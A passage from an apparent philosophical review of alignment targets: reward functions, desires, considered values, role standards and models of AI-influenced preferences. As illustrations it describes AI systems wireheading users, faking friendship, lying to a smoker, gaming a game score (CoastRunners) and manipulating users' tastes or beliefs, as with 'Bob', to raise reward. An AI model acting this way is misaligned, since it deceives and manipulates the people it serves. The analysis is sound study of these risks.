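So far the argument has assumed that people get their rewards from things like meals and friends. In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment, and a "critic" in the environment sends back a reward signal. In Barto's view, the agent corresponds only to the part of an animal's brain that learns from reward, not to the whole animal, and the critic is another part of the same nervous system. The learner's environment therefore includes the rest of the animal's brain and body. All reward signals arise inside the animal, although a word of praise, a drink of water or a memory may trigger them.

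Butlin concludes that if the learner is a small system inside the head and reward is the signal that reaches it, direct brain stimulation could produce a life very high in reward. Stimulation can act as a reward: James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that electrical stimulation of certain brain areas reinforces behaviour in rats. An AI that maximized the commuter's reward signal would not need to bring her coffee if it could stimulate her brain with an electrode. Researchers call this wireheading.

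Barto's own distinction between rewards and reward signals suggests a reply. Rewards are objects or events, such as a meal, while reward signals are what the brain produces in response. Butlin's definition of the human reward function concerns how a person treats stimuli, so it seems to score the meal rather than the signal. An AI that counted meals, friendships and injuries would give no credit to an electrode, which provides none of these.

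However, this reply depends on where the AI locates the stimulus. A meal affects the brain through a chain of causes, and an AI could treat any link in the chain as the thing to promote.

| What the AI treats as rewarding | What it could provide instead of the real thing |
|---|---|
| Nourishing food and real friends | Nothing |
| A sweet taste and friendly conversation | Saccharin and a chatbot that pretends to be a friend |
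| The activity that tastes and voices cause in the senses | A simulation |
| The signal that drives learning | An electrode |

A good life needs the first row. How the brain learns seems to fit the later rows better, because hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin and innate circuits can respond only to what reaches them. Butlin's case for reward functions assumed that high social reward requires real relationships. If a chatbot convinced the commuter for years that it was a human friend, she might get the same reward from it as from Anna until she found out. A designer could tell the AI to count only real friends, but that would rely on a belief about what is good for people, because the commuter's brain doesn't limit the reward to real friends.

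The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a different way to avoid wireheading. He argues that the reward signal is evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, and that people's minds are not trying to maximize the signal itself. Similarly, the mind uses signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Stimulation from an electrode would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knew its source could disregard it.

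Some everyday behavior fits the idea that people don't simply maximize a reward signal. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less as soon as she reads that it contains 600 calories, although she has received no new reward signal. People also regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem and can sometimes resist it, which would be odd if they were trying to maximize a signal. Standard reinforcement learning can also explain the doughnut example, because a learner that plans can use the new information to lower its forecast of future reward.

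If de Font-Reaulx is right, an AI that wanted to promote what the commuter's mind is aiming at should target basic value and use her reward signals as clues to it. But the clues may be systematically misleading. In his example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, and the learner never finds out what it is aiming at. There is also a problem with basic value itself, which is just whatever quantity the mind represents and pursues. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man named Kurt who optimizes for holiness, and we could explain Kurt's behaviour this way even if nothing in the world were holy. Targeting basic value avoids the electrode problem, but we would still have to ask whether a life high in basic value was good for Kurt.

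### Pleasure and the experience machine

The third row of the table resembles a famous thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone connected to it thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, but she is floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Many philosophers judge that this would not be a good life, however pleasant it felt. Butlin therefore recommends being wary of any target on which such a life would score highly.

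How a reward function would rate life in the experience machine depends partly on how pleasure is related to reward. If pleasure is the same thing as reward, any very pleasant life is very rewarding, including life in the machine.

If pleasure is only a signal of reward, a life full of pleasure need not be high in reward. The smell of baking usually means that there is bread, but a machine could produce the smell without any bread. Similarly, the experience machine could give the commuter all the pleasure that normally comes with friendship without the friendship itself, which is what her reward function scores.

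The conclusion also doesn't follow if pleasure is only one of several kinds of reward. Suppose the commuter's ordinary life gives her 5 units of reward from pleasure, 4 from company and 3 from learning, while the machine gives her 10 from pleasure and nothing else. Her ordinary life scores higher, 12 to 10. But the machine would score higher if it could give her 15 units from pleasure, or if it could also fake the company and the learning. Treating pleasure as only one kind of reward therefore leaves open which life scores higher.

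There is some reason to think that pleasure and reward are different. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they couldn't feel seem to have learned from the drug without enjoying it. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in a simple artificial neural network, the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and changes only the connections it will use next time. Since the reward doesn't affect how the network processes the present input, it can't be a feeling that the input is good. He allows that a pleasant experience may work by causing learning, which would make pleasure one cause of learning in people, but not necessarily the only one.

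A hedonist can also question the judgement about the machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard has presented evidence that status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are, affects what people say about it. Nozick's version asks them to give up the life they know. Suppose instead that the commuter learns she has been in the machine all along, that Anna and the café are simulations, and that a technician offers to disconnect her. If living in the real world mattered to her above everything else, she should accept at once, but she might well hesitate.

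People may refuse to enter the experience machine just because they dislike upheaval, which weakens it as evidence against hedonism. But a person's reluctance to leave a simulated life doesn't show that it is as good as a real one, since the same dislike of upheaval could explain the reluctance. Someone who cares a great deal about real friends could still be too attached to simulated ones to give them up. The machine remains a reason for caution about reward functions, but how strong a reason depends on which theory of well-being is right, and a convinced hedonist would not see it as an objection.

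### What evolution selected for

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not they make anyone's life better. Juechems and Summerfield note that researchers sometimes assume that evolution shaped the reward function so that pleasant and unpleasant signals stand in for reproductive success. Such a function could easily reward things that are bad for the person who has it. A strong liking for sugar was useful when food was scarce and is less useful now that sugar is plentiful. If jealousy helped our ancestors keep their mates, selection could have favoured it even if it made them miserable.

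But selection for reproduction can produce more than crude rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define a good innate reward function as one that leads to evolutionary success across a range of environments. In two computer experiments, they found that the best reward functions could produce intrinsic as well as extrinsic motivation. Curiosity may have evolved because it helped people have children, but a curious person can enjoy it for its own sake and learn a lot.

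Serving a person's reward function is also different from serving her genes. Sex evolved to be rewarding because it produces offspring, but a couple who use contraception get the reward without the offspring. An AI serving their reward functions would promote the reward and have no further reason to promote offspring.

Philosophers have developed a more general worry, called an evolutionary debunking argument. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of believing that baobabs are native to Australia, then discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection worked like the pill, shaping our values without tracking the truth about what is valuable, so we have no good reason to trust them.

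The argument casts doubt on our belief that the things a reward function rewards are good for us. It can't show that the reward function itself is unjustified, because a reward function is not a belief. But it casts the same doubt on the list of goods we were using to assess reward functions, because evolution presumably also influenced the philosophers' conviction that friendship is valuable. It doesn't give us a reason to prefer any of the other targets either. Dale and Saad, who don't discuss reward functions, argue that debunking arguments bear on alignment whether the target is people's preferences, the result of some fair procedure or the moral truth.

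They call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial" and don't endorse a sweeping version. They think designers should err towards AIs that change their values too little in response to such arguments. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, though a correct response would not be enough to make an AI safe. They suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed, because a single bad argument would be unlikely to mislead them all.

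The modest version of the evolutionary objection is therefore a stronger argument against reward functions than the sweeping one. We don't need a theory of moral knowledge to see that an innate reward for sugar can harm people when sugar is easy to get. But to decide which innate rewards an AI should promote, we would have to compare each one with an independent account of what is good for people, and the reward function would then no longer be the AI's target by itself.

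### Does steady reward feel good?

Suppose an AI avoided electrodes and machines, and gave the commuter a life with plenty of real food, company and learning. She might still not be very happy, because happiness may depend on how rewards compare with expectations. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) discusses a smartphone experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in which 18,420 people played a 30-round game. In each round, players chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, they rated how happy they were at that moment.

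Suppose someone turns down 30 points for a gamble between 0 and 72, worth an average of 36. Their prediction error is +36 if they win and −36 if they lose. Rutledge and colleagues modelled happiness as a weighted sum of the sure amounts, the expected values of the gambles and the prediction errors. The prediction errors had the largest weight (0.8), followed by sure amounts (0.52) and expected values (0.35).

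Daswani and Leike go further and define happiness as the prediction error itself:

happiness = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" equates pleasure with the reward, r, so under its definition of happiness a pleasant moment can be an unhappy one. For example, a passenger called Mary gets a free drink on a plane, and as she starts to drink it she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small, unexpected reward, but she now expects much less future reward, so she is unhappy.

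There is a formal reason not to define happiness as reward. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, and the learner faces essentially the same problem as before. If happiness were reward, adding a large positive number would make the learner much happier without altering anything that matters to it. This is also a problem for the idea of a high-reward life. If we know a reward function only through its effects on learning, we can tell that one life would be more rewarding for a person than another of the same length, but not whether the reward in either life is above zero. An AI could not tell whether the person would gain from a longer life, because a day worth −1 becomes a day worth +1 if we add 2 to every reward.

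The definition also implies that steady reward brings no lasting happiness. Suppose the commuter gets a reward of 1 every day, she knows this, and γ is 0.9. She values an endless series of such days at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so her happiness each day is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Then an assistant improves her life so that she gets a reward of 10 every day, and she learns at once that the improvement is permanent. She now values her future at 100, and her happiness that day is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 90. The next day it is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. From then on she gets ten times as much reward as before the improvement, but is exactly as happy.

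If nobody tells her and she has to learn from experience, her happiness fades more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is 9 on the first day, about 3.3 after 100 days and about 0.2 after a year. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that a learner that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck can surprise it, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. They connect this with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning a lottery or having a serious accident. Most of the studies they cite found this tendency.

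The evidence for the definition is weak. When Daswani and Leike tested it on the data from the smartphone game, its predictions correlated with players' ratings at 0.56 on average. Rutledge and colleagues' model reached 0.60, but a model in which happiness is just accumulated reward reached 0.59. The average round was worth only a few points, so prediction errors and rewards were almost the same, and the data couldn't separate them. Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive. The definition also doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others. Ratings made between bets on a phone may also have little to do with how happy someone is with her life.

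Even if the definition is right, zero may not be bad, because it marks a person's usual level, which could be quiet contentment. A woman who has got used to her health and her friends still has them, and most of the goods on Butlin's list don't disappear when she stops noticing them. Fading happiness is a more serious problem for hedonists, who think happiness is the only thing that makes a life good.

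Making happiness in this sense the target instead of reward would not help either. Daswani and Leike point out that a learner could be happy at every step if it kept its expectations lower than any possible outcome, but it would then do nothing sensible. An assistant could do this to the commuter by telling her every evening that the next day would be dreadful. Every cup of coffee would pleasantly surprise her, and she would have no reason to look for a better café.

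Rewards that depend on bodily needs lead to a similar puzzle. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, someone already at all her setpoints can get no more reward. Juechems and Summerfield, who add learned setpoints to the bodily ones, suggest that keeping all of one's goals in balance is roughly what people call "wellbeing". If so, a person with high wellbeing would receive very little reward. An AI that used the whole formula would still have no reason to make her thirsty, because she would lose as much reward by becoming thirsty as she would regain by drinking, and the later gain counts for less. But an AI that counted only the reward from drinking would have a reason to keep water from her until she was thirsty.

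## Are desires or considered values a better target?

Designers could choose among a person's innate rewards by looking at what she wants, or at what she would want if she were informed and had time to reflect. But then her desires or considered values might be a better target than the reward function itself.

### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI could follow, mainly for the case of one AI serving one person.

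| What the AI follows | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|
| Instructions: exactly what she tells it to do | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions: what she means | She may be misinformed or mean harm, and she can't direct a very fast AI at every step |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm themselves or others |
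| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | She might still want to harm herself or others |
| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Something can be in her interest and still be wrong, such as stealing |
| Values: what the AI morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | People disagree about the right principles and about who should choose them |

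Informed preferences are roughly the same as a person's considered values. Gabriel uses "values" more narrowly, to mean moral beliefs about how an AI should act.

Gabriel's objection to literal instructions should matter less as AI improves. In the computer game *CoastRunners*, an agent trained to maximize its score drove in circles instead of finishing the race, but an AI that understood what its designers meant would have finished. More intelligence won't resolve his objection to informed preferences, which comes from David Hume. Hume thought that reasoning and information help us get what we want but can't rule out any ultimate aim. Someone could know every relevant fact and still want to hurt his neighbour, or to spend his life counting blades of grass. Kant, Derek Parfit and others think that reason does rule out some aims, but they disagree about which ones, so Gabriel would rather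 not base an AI's design on their theories.

He favours moral principles because they can combine several of the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, people may do as they wish unless they would harm someone else, so an AI that followed it would serve its user's wishes up to a limit. But even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful AI would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He considers three ways to find them:

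- *Existing agreement.* Many traditions support human rights, for different reasons. Rights against violence have the widest support but give an AI little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.
- *Hypothetical agreement.* John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks such people would want AI to be safe and might want humans to keep some control over it. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off most.
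- *Adding up people's views*, by voting or in some other way. Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that any consistent rule for doing this violates some condition that looks very mild.

Fair principles would limit what the smoker's assistant could do to other people on her behalf. But buying her cigarettes and booking the clinic could both be fair to everyone else, so to choose between them, the assistant still needs a target that concerns her.

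### Desires as they are

An AI assistant could serve the desires the commuter has now. The main argument for this is that it respects her autonomy, since adults are generally entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Suppose she wants to spend her savings on a small boat, and the assistant predicts she will tire of it within a year. The assistant should tell her. But if she still wants the boat, and the assistant refuses to help because a wiser version of her would want something else, it is treating her like a child. She also knows about most of her desires and can defend or revise them, which she can't do with a reward function she has never seen.

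Desires also have an advantage over reward functions when an AI can fake the things people care about. A chatbot posing as a friend would not satisfy the commuter's desire for real friendship, even if she never found out.

Appealing to autonomy doesn't help much when a person's desires conflict, since a smoker's craving and her desire to quit are both her own. The appeal is also weaker when ignorance, deprivation or persuasion has shaped what someone wants.

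Ignorance is the easiest of these to deal with. An assistant can correct a false belief, such as the man's belief in his supplement, and still serve what he ultimately wants. Deprivation can change what a person ultimately wants, as it did for the woman in the town with no college. Gabriel cites Sen's point that people who have had little opportunity may come to believe that they are entitled to no more. An AI that gave everybody what they wanted would then do the least for these people. Persuasion can work without any false belief. If years of advertising made smoking seem glamorous to the smoker, there may be no particular error for her assistant to point out.

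In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that bad institutions shape many people's desires. They cite surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, where about nine in ten people say that getting a job through personal connections is common. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half say that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as sensible adaptations to corrupt institutions and warn that an AI that helped people act on these attitudes would strengthen those institutions.

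The figure about jobs measures what people think happens, so it is weak evidence of what they want. A graduate may ask her uncle for a job and wish that nobody had to. The answers about bribery do concern attitudes, but Kazeev and Phan believe that people everywhere would like a fair society where they could trust one another. If they are right, their evidence supports asking what people would want on reflection, rather than serving the desires they have in a bad situation.

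### The ideal adviser

Peter Railton developed the best-known version of that idea. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed and rational version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink clear liquids instead. On Railton's theory, what is good for a person is what their idealized self would want them to want in their actual situation.

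This differs from what the idealized self would want for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a book about dehydration, because he already knows everything in it, but he may well want Lonnie to read one.

The theory deals well with most of the mistaken desires that cause problems for an assistant. An informed version of the commuter would know that the bakery had changed its recipe, and an informed version of the woman in the town with no college would know what studying was like. The adviser would also know how rewarding each option was, and could give that fact whatever weight she thought it deserved. This makes considered values more flexible than a reward function, which always treats nicotine as a reward in learning, even if the person thinks it shouldn't matter.

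Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) extends the approach to all of humanity. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B.

Yudkowsky's AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. He names three problems. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone's extrapolated wishes would be, "muddle" is conflict within them, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as she is now. Fred's case involves almost no distance, because he will agree as soon as he sees inside the boxes.

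Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal still defines the right answer as what humanity would want, so designers would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before they could use it. This objection is serious when the AI must predict what everybody would want after long reflection, because nobody has done that reflection and could confirm the prediction. It matters less for an assistant that can give its user a missing fact and ask what she wants now.

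### An incoherent adviser, or a stranger

Two philosophers have argued that the fully informed adviser may not make sense even in principle. One of them, David Sobel, argues in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that to compare all the lives a person could lead, she needs to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be never having known any other life. An adviser who also knew what it was like to be a city banker could not have that experience.

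She could live the lives one after another, but then each life would affect how she experienced the next. The order would matter less if she forgot each life before starting another and remembered them all at the end. Sobel replies that we have no reason to expect one stable ranking from someone who suddenly remembers so many lives in which she cared about very different things. He adds that an adviser who knew so much might see our ordinary lives as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

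Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), questions the adviser's authority. How people take in information depends on their temperament, interests and abilities, and a person who could fully appreciate everything would have to be very different from anyone we know. The commuter might reasonably ask why that stranger's opinion should decide what is good for her. To be fully informed about the highly addictive drug, for example, the adviser would have to know exactly how it feels, and that knowledge might leave the adviser craving it. The actual woman, who refuses the drug, would hardly accept that craving as a better guide to what is good for her.

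Defenders have several replies, and each has a cost:

- The adviser could be someone who cares about the actual person, so she would not dismiss that person's life with contempt. But caring about someone means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.
- The adviser could have only the information relevant to one decision. She would need one fact about the supplement, and she would not have to live as a banker. This version is much more realistic, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them.
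- An AI could model several advisers, each informed in a different way, and follow them only where they agreed. They would probably agree about Lonnie's milk, but not about whether to join an Amish community.
- The person as she is now could have a say in who advises her. Rosati suggested in 1996 that an idealized self's wishes matter only if the actual person, thinking under ordinary good conditions, would care about them. The woman could then reject an adviser who craved the drug. A person whose upbringing had taught her to distrust education might also reject an adviser who had been to college.

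These changes replace a complete theory of a person's good with a set of modest corrections. That may be enough for an assistant, which rarely has to rank whole lives. For example, helping the commuter choose between a pastry and toast doesn't require knowing what it is like to be Amish.

Even modest corrections give an AI a reason to deceive. Kazeev and Phan point out that people stick to a treatment more reliably when they have too much confidence in it, so an AI that optimized only for outcomes would learn to exaggerate. An assistant that knew the smoker would be glad to have quit might tell her that one cigarette would certainly undo three weeks of progress. Kazeev and Phan would rule this out by making honesty a constraint that no benefit to the user could override. Designers who chose considered values as the target would need a similar constraint, unless they were confident that the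 idealized smoker would also object to the lie.

### Reward as evidence about values

Railton's adviser and the reward function may be more closely connected than they look. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, proposed in 2024 that reward is the evidence from which people learn about their own values. They start from remarks like "I thought I wanted it, but when I tried it, it was disappointing," which describe mistaken beliefs about oneself. Someone who decides that a former ambition was only a social script is also revising such a belief. So people seem to have beliefs about their own values, which they update as they learn more.

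In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish:

1. It tastes good. The pleasant taste is a reward, so he raises his estimate of how much he values the dish.
2. Somebody tells him that he is eating ant larvae. He pictures them squirming and feels disgust, which is a negative reward, so he lowers his estimate.
3. Somebody else tells him that the dish is very healthy. He feels no new reward, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate again.
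4. He thinks about the disgust. He knows that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, and that this would make him feel disgust whatever he valued. He partly reverses the earlier drop, though he still feels some disgust.

Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose that before he feels the disgust, he thinks there is a 30% chance that eating larvae really conflicts with his values, and that if it does, he has a 90% chance of feeling disgust. If he thinks that he would otherwise feel disgust only 10% of the time, then once he feels it the chance of a conflict rises to

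(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

Then he remembers his reflex and realizes he would have a 60% chance of feeling disgust even without a conflict. Replacing 0.1 with 0.6 lowers the result to 39%, so his disgust is still evidence of a conflict, but much weaker than before.

De Font-Reaulx also treats the reward signal as evidence, but about basic value. Wentworth and Lorell are more concerned with what people believe about themselves. Ordinary planning could explain both the third step and the doughnut example. The fourth step is more distinctive because the diner judges one of his own rewards misleading.

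### Is there anything to learn about?

Steven Byrnes agrees that desires change as people learn and think, but he doesn't think they converge on anything in particular. Saying that someone is learning *about* her values implies that they do, because it assumes there is a fact for her beliefs to approach.

Wentworth and Lorell admit that they don't yet understand what would make a belief about one's values correspond to something real. They compare such a belief to one about which room of a flat a dog is in. Someone can be wrong about the room and still have a belief about a real dog, but if there is no dog, the belief isn't about anything. They suspect that only some of a person's beliefs about her values are about something real.

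Byrnes also thinks that their definition describes desires rather than what people ordinarily mean by "values". Someone who stays in bed when he is late for work wants the comfort of the pillow but doesn't like the idea of himself lying there. Byrnes would call the comfort a desire and not a value, because on his account people value something only if they also like the idea of themselves doing it. Wentworth replies that desires tend to concern immediate rewards, while values are what a person takes to be the deeper sources of those rewards. On this view, if someone wants to stay in bed but doesn't like the idea of himself doing so, he has evidence that one of the two signals is misleading.

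Byrnes suggests testing whether a person would be as happy to lose a desire as to satisfy it. If his nose itches, he doesn't mind whether an AI scratches it or stops the itch. But if he wants children, he would not accept an AI removing that desire as a solution. An assistant can find out which desires people want to keep by asking them, whether or not deeper values lie behind those desires.

If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an AI should treat a person's rewards, words and choices as evidence of their underlying values. It could discount the smoker's response to nicotine, as the diner discounts his disgust, because nicotine acts on her reward system regardless of what she values. More evidence should bring the AI closer to the right answer. The order of the evidence wouldn't matter, because someone who updates correctly on the same facts reaches the same conclusion whichever he hears first.

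If Byrnes is right, the order of a person's experiences could matter a great deal. A man who sees a film about insect farming before he tastes escamoles may never eat them. If he had loved them since childhood, he might laugh at the film. Both versions of him are informed and reflective, and neither has made a mistake. An AI would not find a real attitude to escamoles in him, and could learn only what he wants now, which of those desires he would like to keep, and how they would change under different influences.

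### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject all preferences as a target, including informed ones. They first argue that a preference is only a ranking of two options, which people construct from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Like Sotala, they think an AI that has learned only the ranking will often make mistakes when it faces new options.

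A second argument is that people can fail to have a preference. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She might prefer neither and still not think them equally good. A utility function has to assign each option a number. If both get 10, adding a small bonus to moving, such as a free suitcase, should raise it to 10.01 and make her prefer to move. But she would probably remain just as torn.

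Preferences also change in ways that are not corrections. A person may take up an art form to learn to love it. Her later preferences aren't better informed than her earlier ones in the way that Fred's are once he has seen inside the boxes. Telling an AI to follow informed preferences therefore doesn't determine which of hers it should serve.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI with standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It pays attention to the values behind the user's requests, lets those values develop, and doesn't harm other people on the user's behalf. The paper argues that much existing training already works this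 way. Raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard, even if developers describe the result as the raters' preference.

The people an AI affects should agree on these standards, or the AI should follow those they would agree on in a fair negotiation. For example, most users might enjoy an assistant that could write stories using copyrighted material. Adding up their preferences would allow it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Where people can't agree, they can often run separate systems that affect nobody else. The paper expresses hope that they will at least accept minimum safety standards in the most dangerous cases.

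Kazeev and Phan share the paper's doubts about preferences but think that negotiation could lead to agreement on bad values. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most adults do. Kazeev and Phan would instead have developers train an AI to be competent while meeting fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and allow cultural variation only where those standards are met.

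Kazeev and Phan's objection is strong against ordinary bargaining, in which a powerful majority could get its way. It is weaker against a stricter standard that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also considers, under which developers must justify an AI's aims to everyone affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A child, for example, could reasonably reject a rule that allowed adults to hit him. But someone has to judge what is reasonable, and much of the protection they want their floor to provide will depend on that judgement.

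Neither proposal removes the need to learn about the individual. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, as a separate task from learning how to help. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal. When the smoker asks for cigarettes after three weeks without one, role-based standards require her assistant to be honest, take her desire to quit seriously and leave the decision to her. The assistant still has to learn how much her desire to quit matters to her compared with the party.

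### Asking people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to get this information by interviewing people. They complain that alignment researchers who collect "values" from the public often end up with vague remarks, such as that an AI should be fun. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, and would like one intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

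A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks each participant what an AI should consider when answering a difficult question. If they reply with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to. It records the answers on a "values card". Two people who say they value honesty may get different cards, because one pays attention to how strong their evidence is and the other to how a listener might misunderstand them.

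GPT-4 then writes short stories in which a person moves from choosing by one card's value to choosing by another's, and participants judge whether the person has become wiser. If most agree, the system adds an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. These arrows form a network called a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. If one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, a simple count gives A and D one vote each. PageRank puts D ahead because its vote comes from a card that already has support.

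Five hundred Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex and politics, tried the process. Each picked one of three questions: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking about a son who wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking for a description of the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% of participants completed a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same proportion thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top.

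On the abortion question, a woman who had considered an abortion herself contributed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though Klingefjord and colleagues report only some instances of this.

High satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write stories that would make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. Participants who said yes may have been responding to how well the story was told. GPT-4 also ran the interviews and worded the cards, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that its biases could affect the results.

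Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards were useful for questions other than the ones that produced them. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time they saw them, and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply widely. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to distinguish between advice about abortion and homework, which would undermine the claim that they are more precise than the principles in a constitution.

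*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* welcomes the method as a step away from preferences, but notes that it suits only language-based assistants and lacks a more general theory. The trial also left the hardest part, training a model on the graph, for later work. The graph itself combines 500 people's judgements about how an AI should advise somebody else. The smoker could use the same interview to work out what matters to her, and her assistant could keep the card. But the graph's arrows would show which values other people thought wiser, and she might disagree with them.

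## What if the AI can change what people want?

An assistant might change the smoker's values by interviewing her about them, or through two years of advice and reminders. The targets discussed so far treat a person's values as something for the AI to discover. If the AI can also change them, it can get a high score either by giving her what she wants or by making her want something easier to provide.

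Suppose the commuter likes long novels, and her assistant's score is how satisfied she is with her evenings. Novels she will love are hard to find, and she finishes each one in a week, but short videos never run out. If a few weeks of videos would make her happy with almost any video, the assistant will score better by showing her videos for those weeks. It can learn to do this without anyone programming it to manipulate her, because training reinforces whatever actions lead to high scores, and changing her tastes may be one of them.

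### A model in which wants change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. Their version, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The probability of what happens next is

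T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ at the same time. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores actions from the point of view of someone in that state.

Carroll and colleagues use R_θ to mean whatever the best available learning method would infer from a person's feedback at the time. This differs from the human reward function in Butlin's sense. It is closer to the person's current desires, mixed with her biases and passing moods.

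In their main example, a man called Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, which we can treat as a day, an AI can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores a day of conspiracy content at −100, and the believer scores it at +100. Suppose both score a day of nothing at 0, and the AI plans ten days ahead.

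If the AI scores every day by Bob's initial wants, ten days of conspiracy content are worth −1,000, so it does nothing. If it scores each day by what Bob wants on that day, the first day costs 100 but each of the other nine is worth 100:

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

It therefore turns him into a believer on the first day and keeps him one. Asking Bob doesn't settle which objective is right, because the original Bob would not want the content even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it even if he stopped believing.

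A modeller could return to a single reward function by treating Bob's outlook as part of the state, as modellers do with hunger. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either amounts to scoring each day by what Bob wants that day or leaves open which of his outlooks to use for scoring.

### Eight objectives

They compare eight objectives an AI could have in such a model. The middle column applies each one to Bob, with the numbers above.

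| How the AI scores its plan | What it does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each day by his wants on that day | Makes him a believer | Rewards the AI for giving him wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Every day by his wants at the end | Makes him a believer, even in a one-day plan | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Every day by his wants at the start | Nothing | Can lock in his present wants |
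| Each day by the wants he would have had without the AI | Nothing | Gives up on helping him improve on those wants |
| Each day by his wants on that day, with any influence on them forbidden | Nothing | Often leaves no option except doing nothing |
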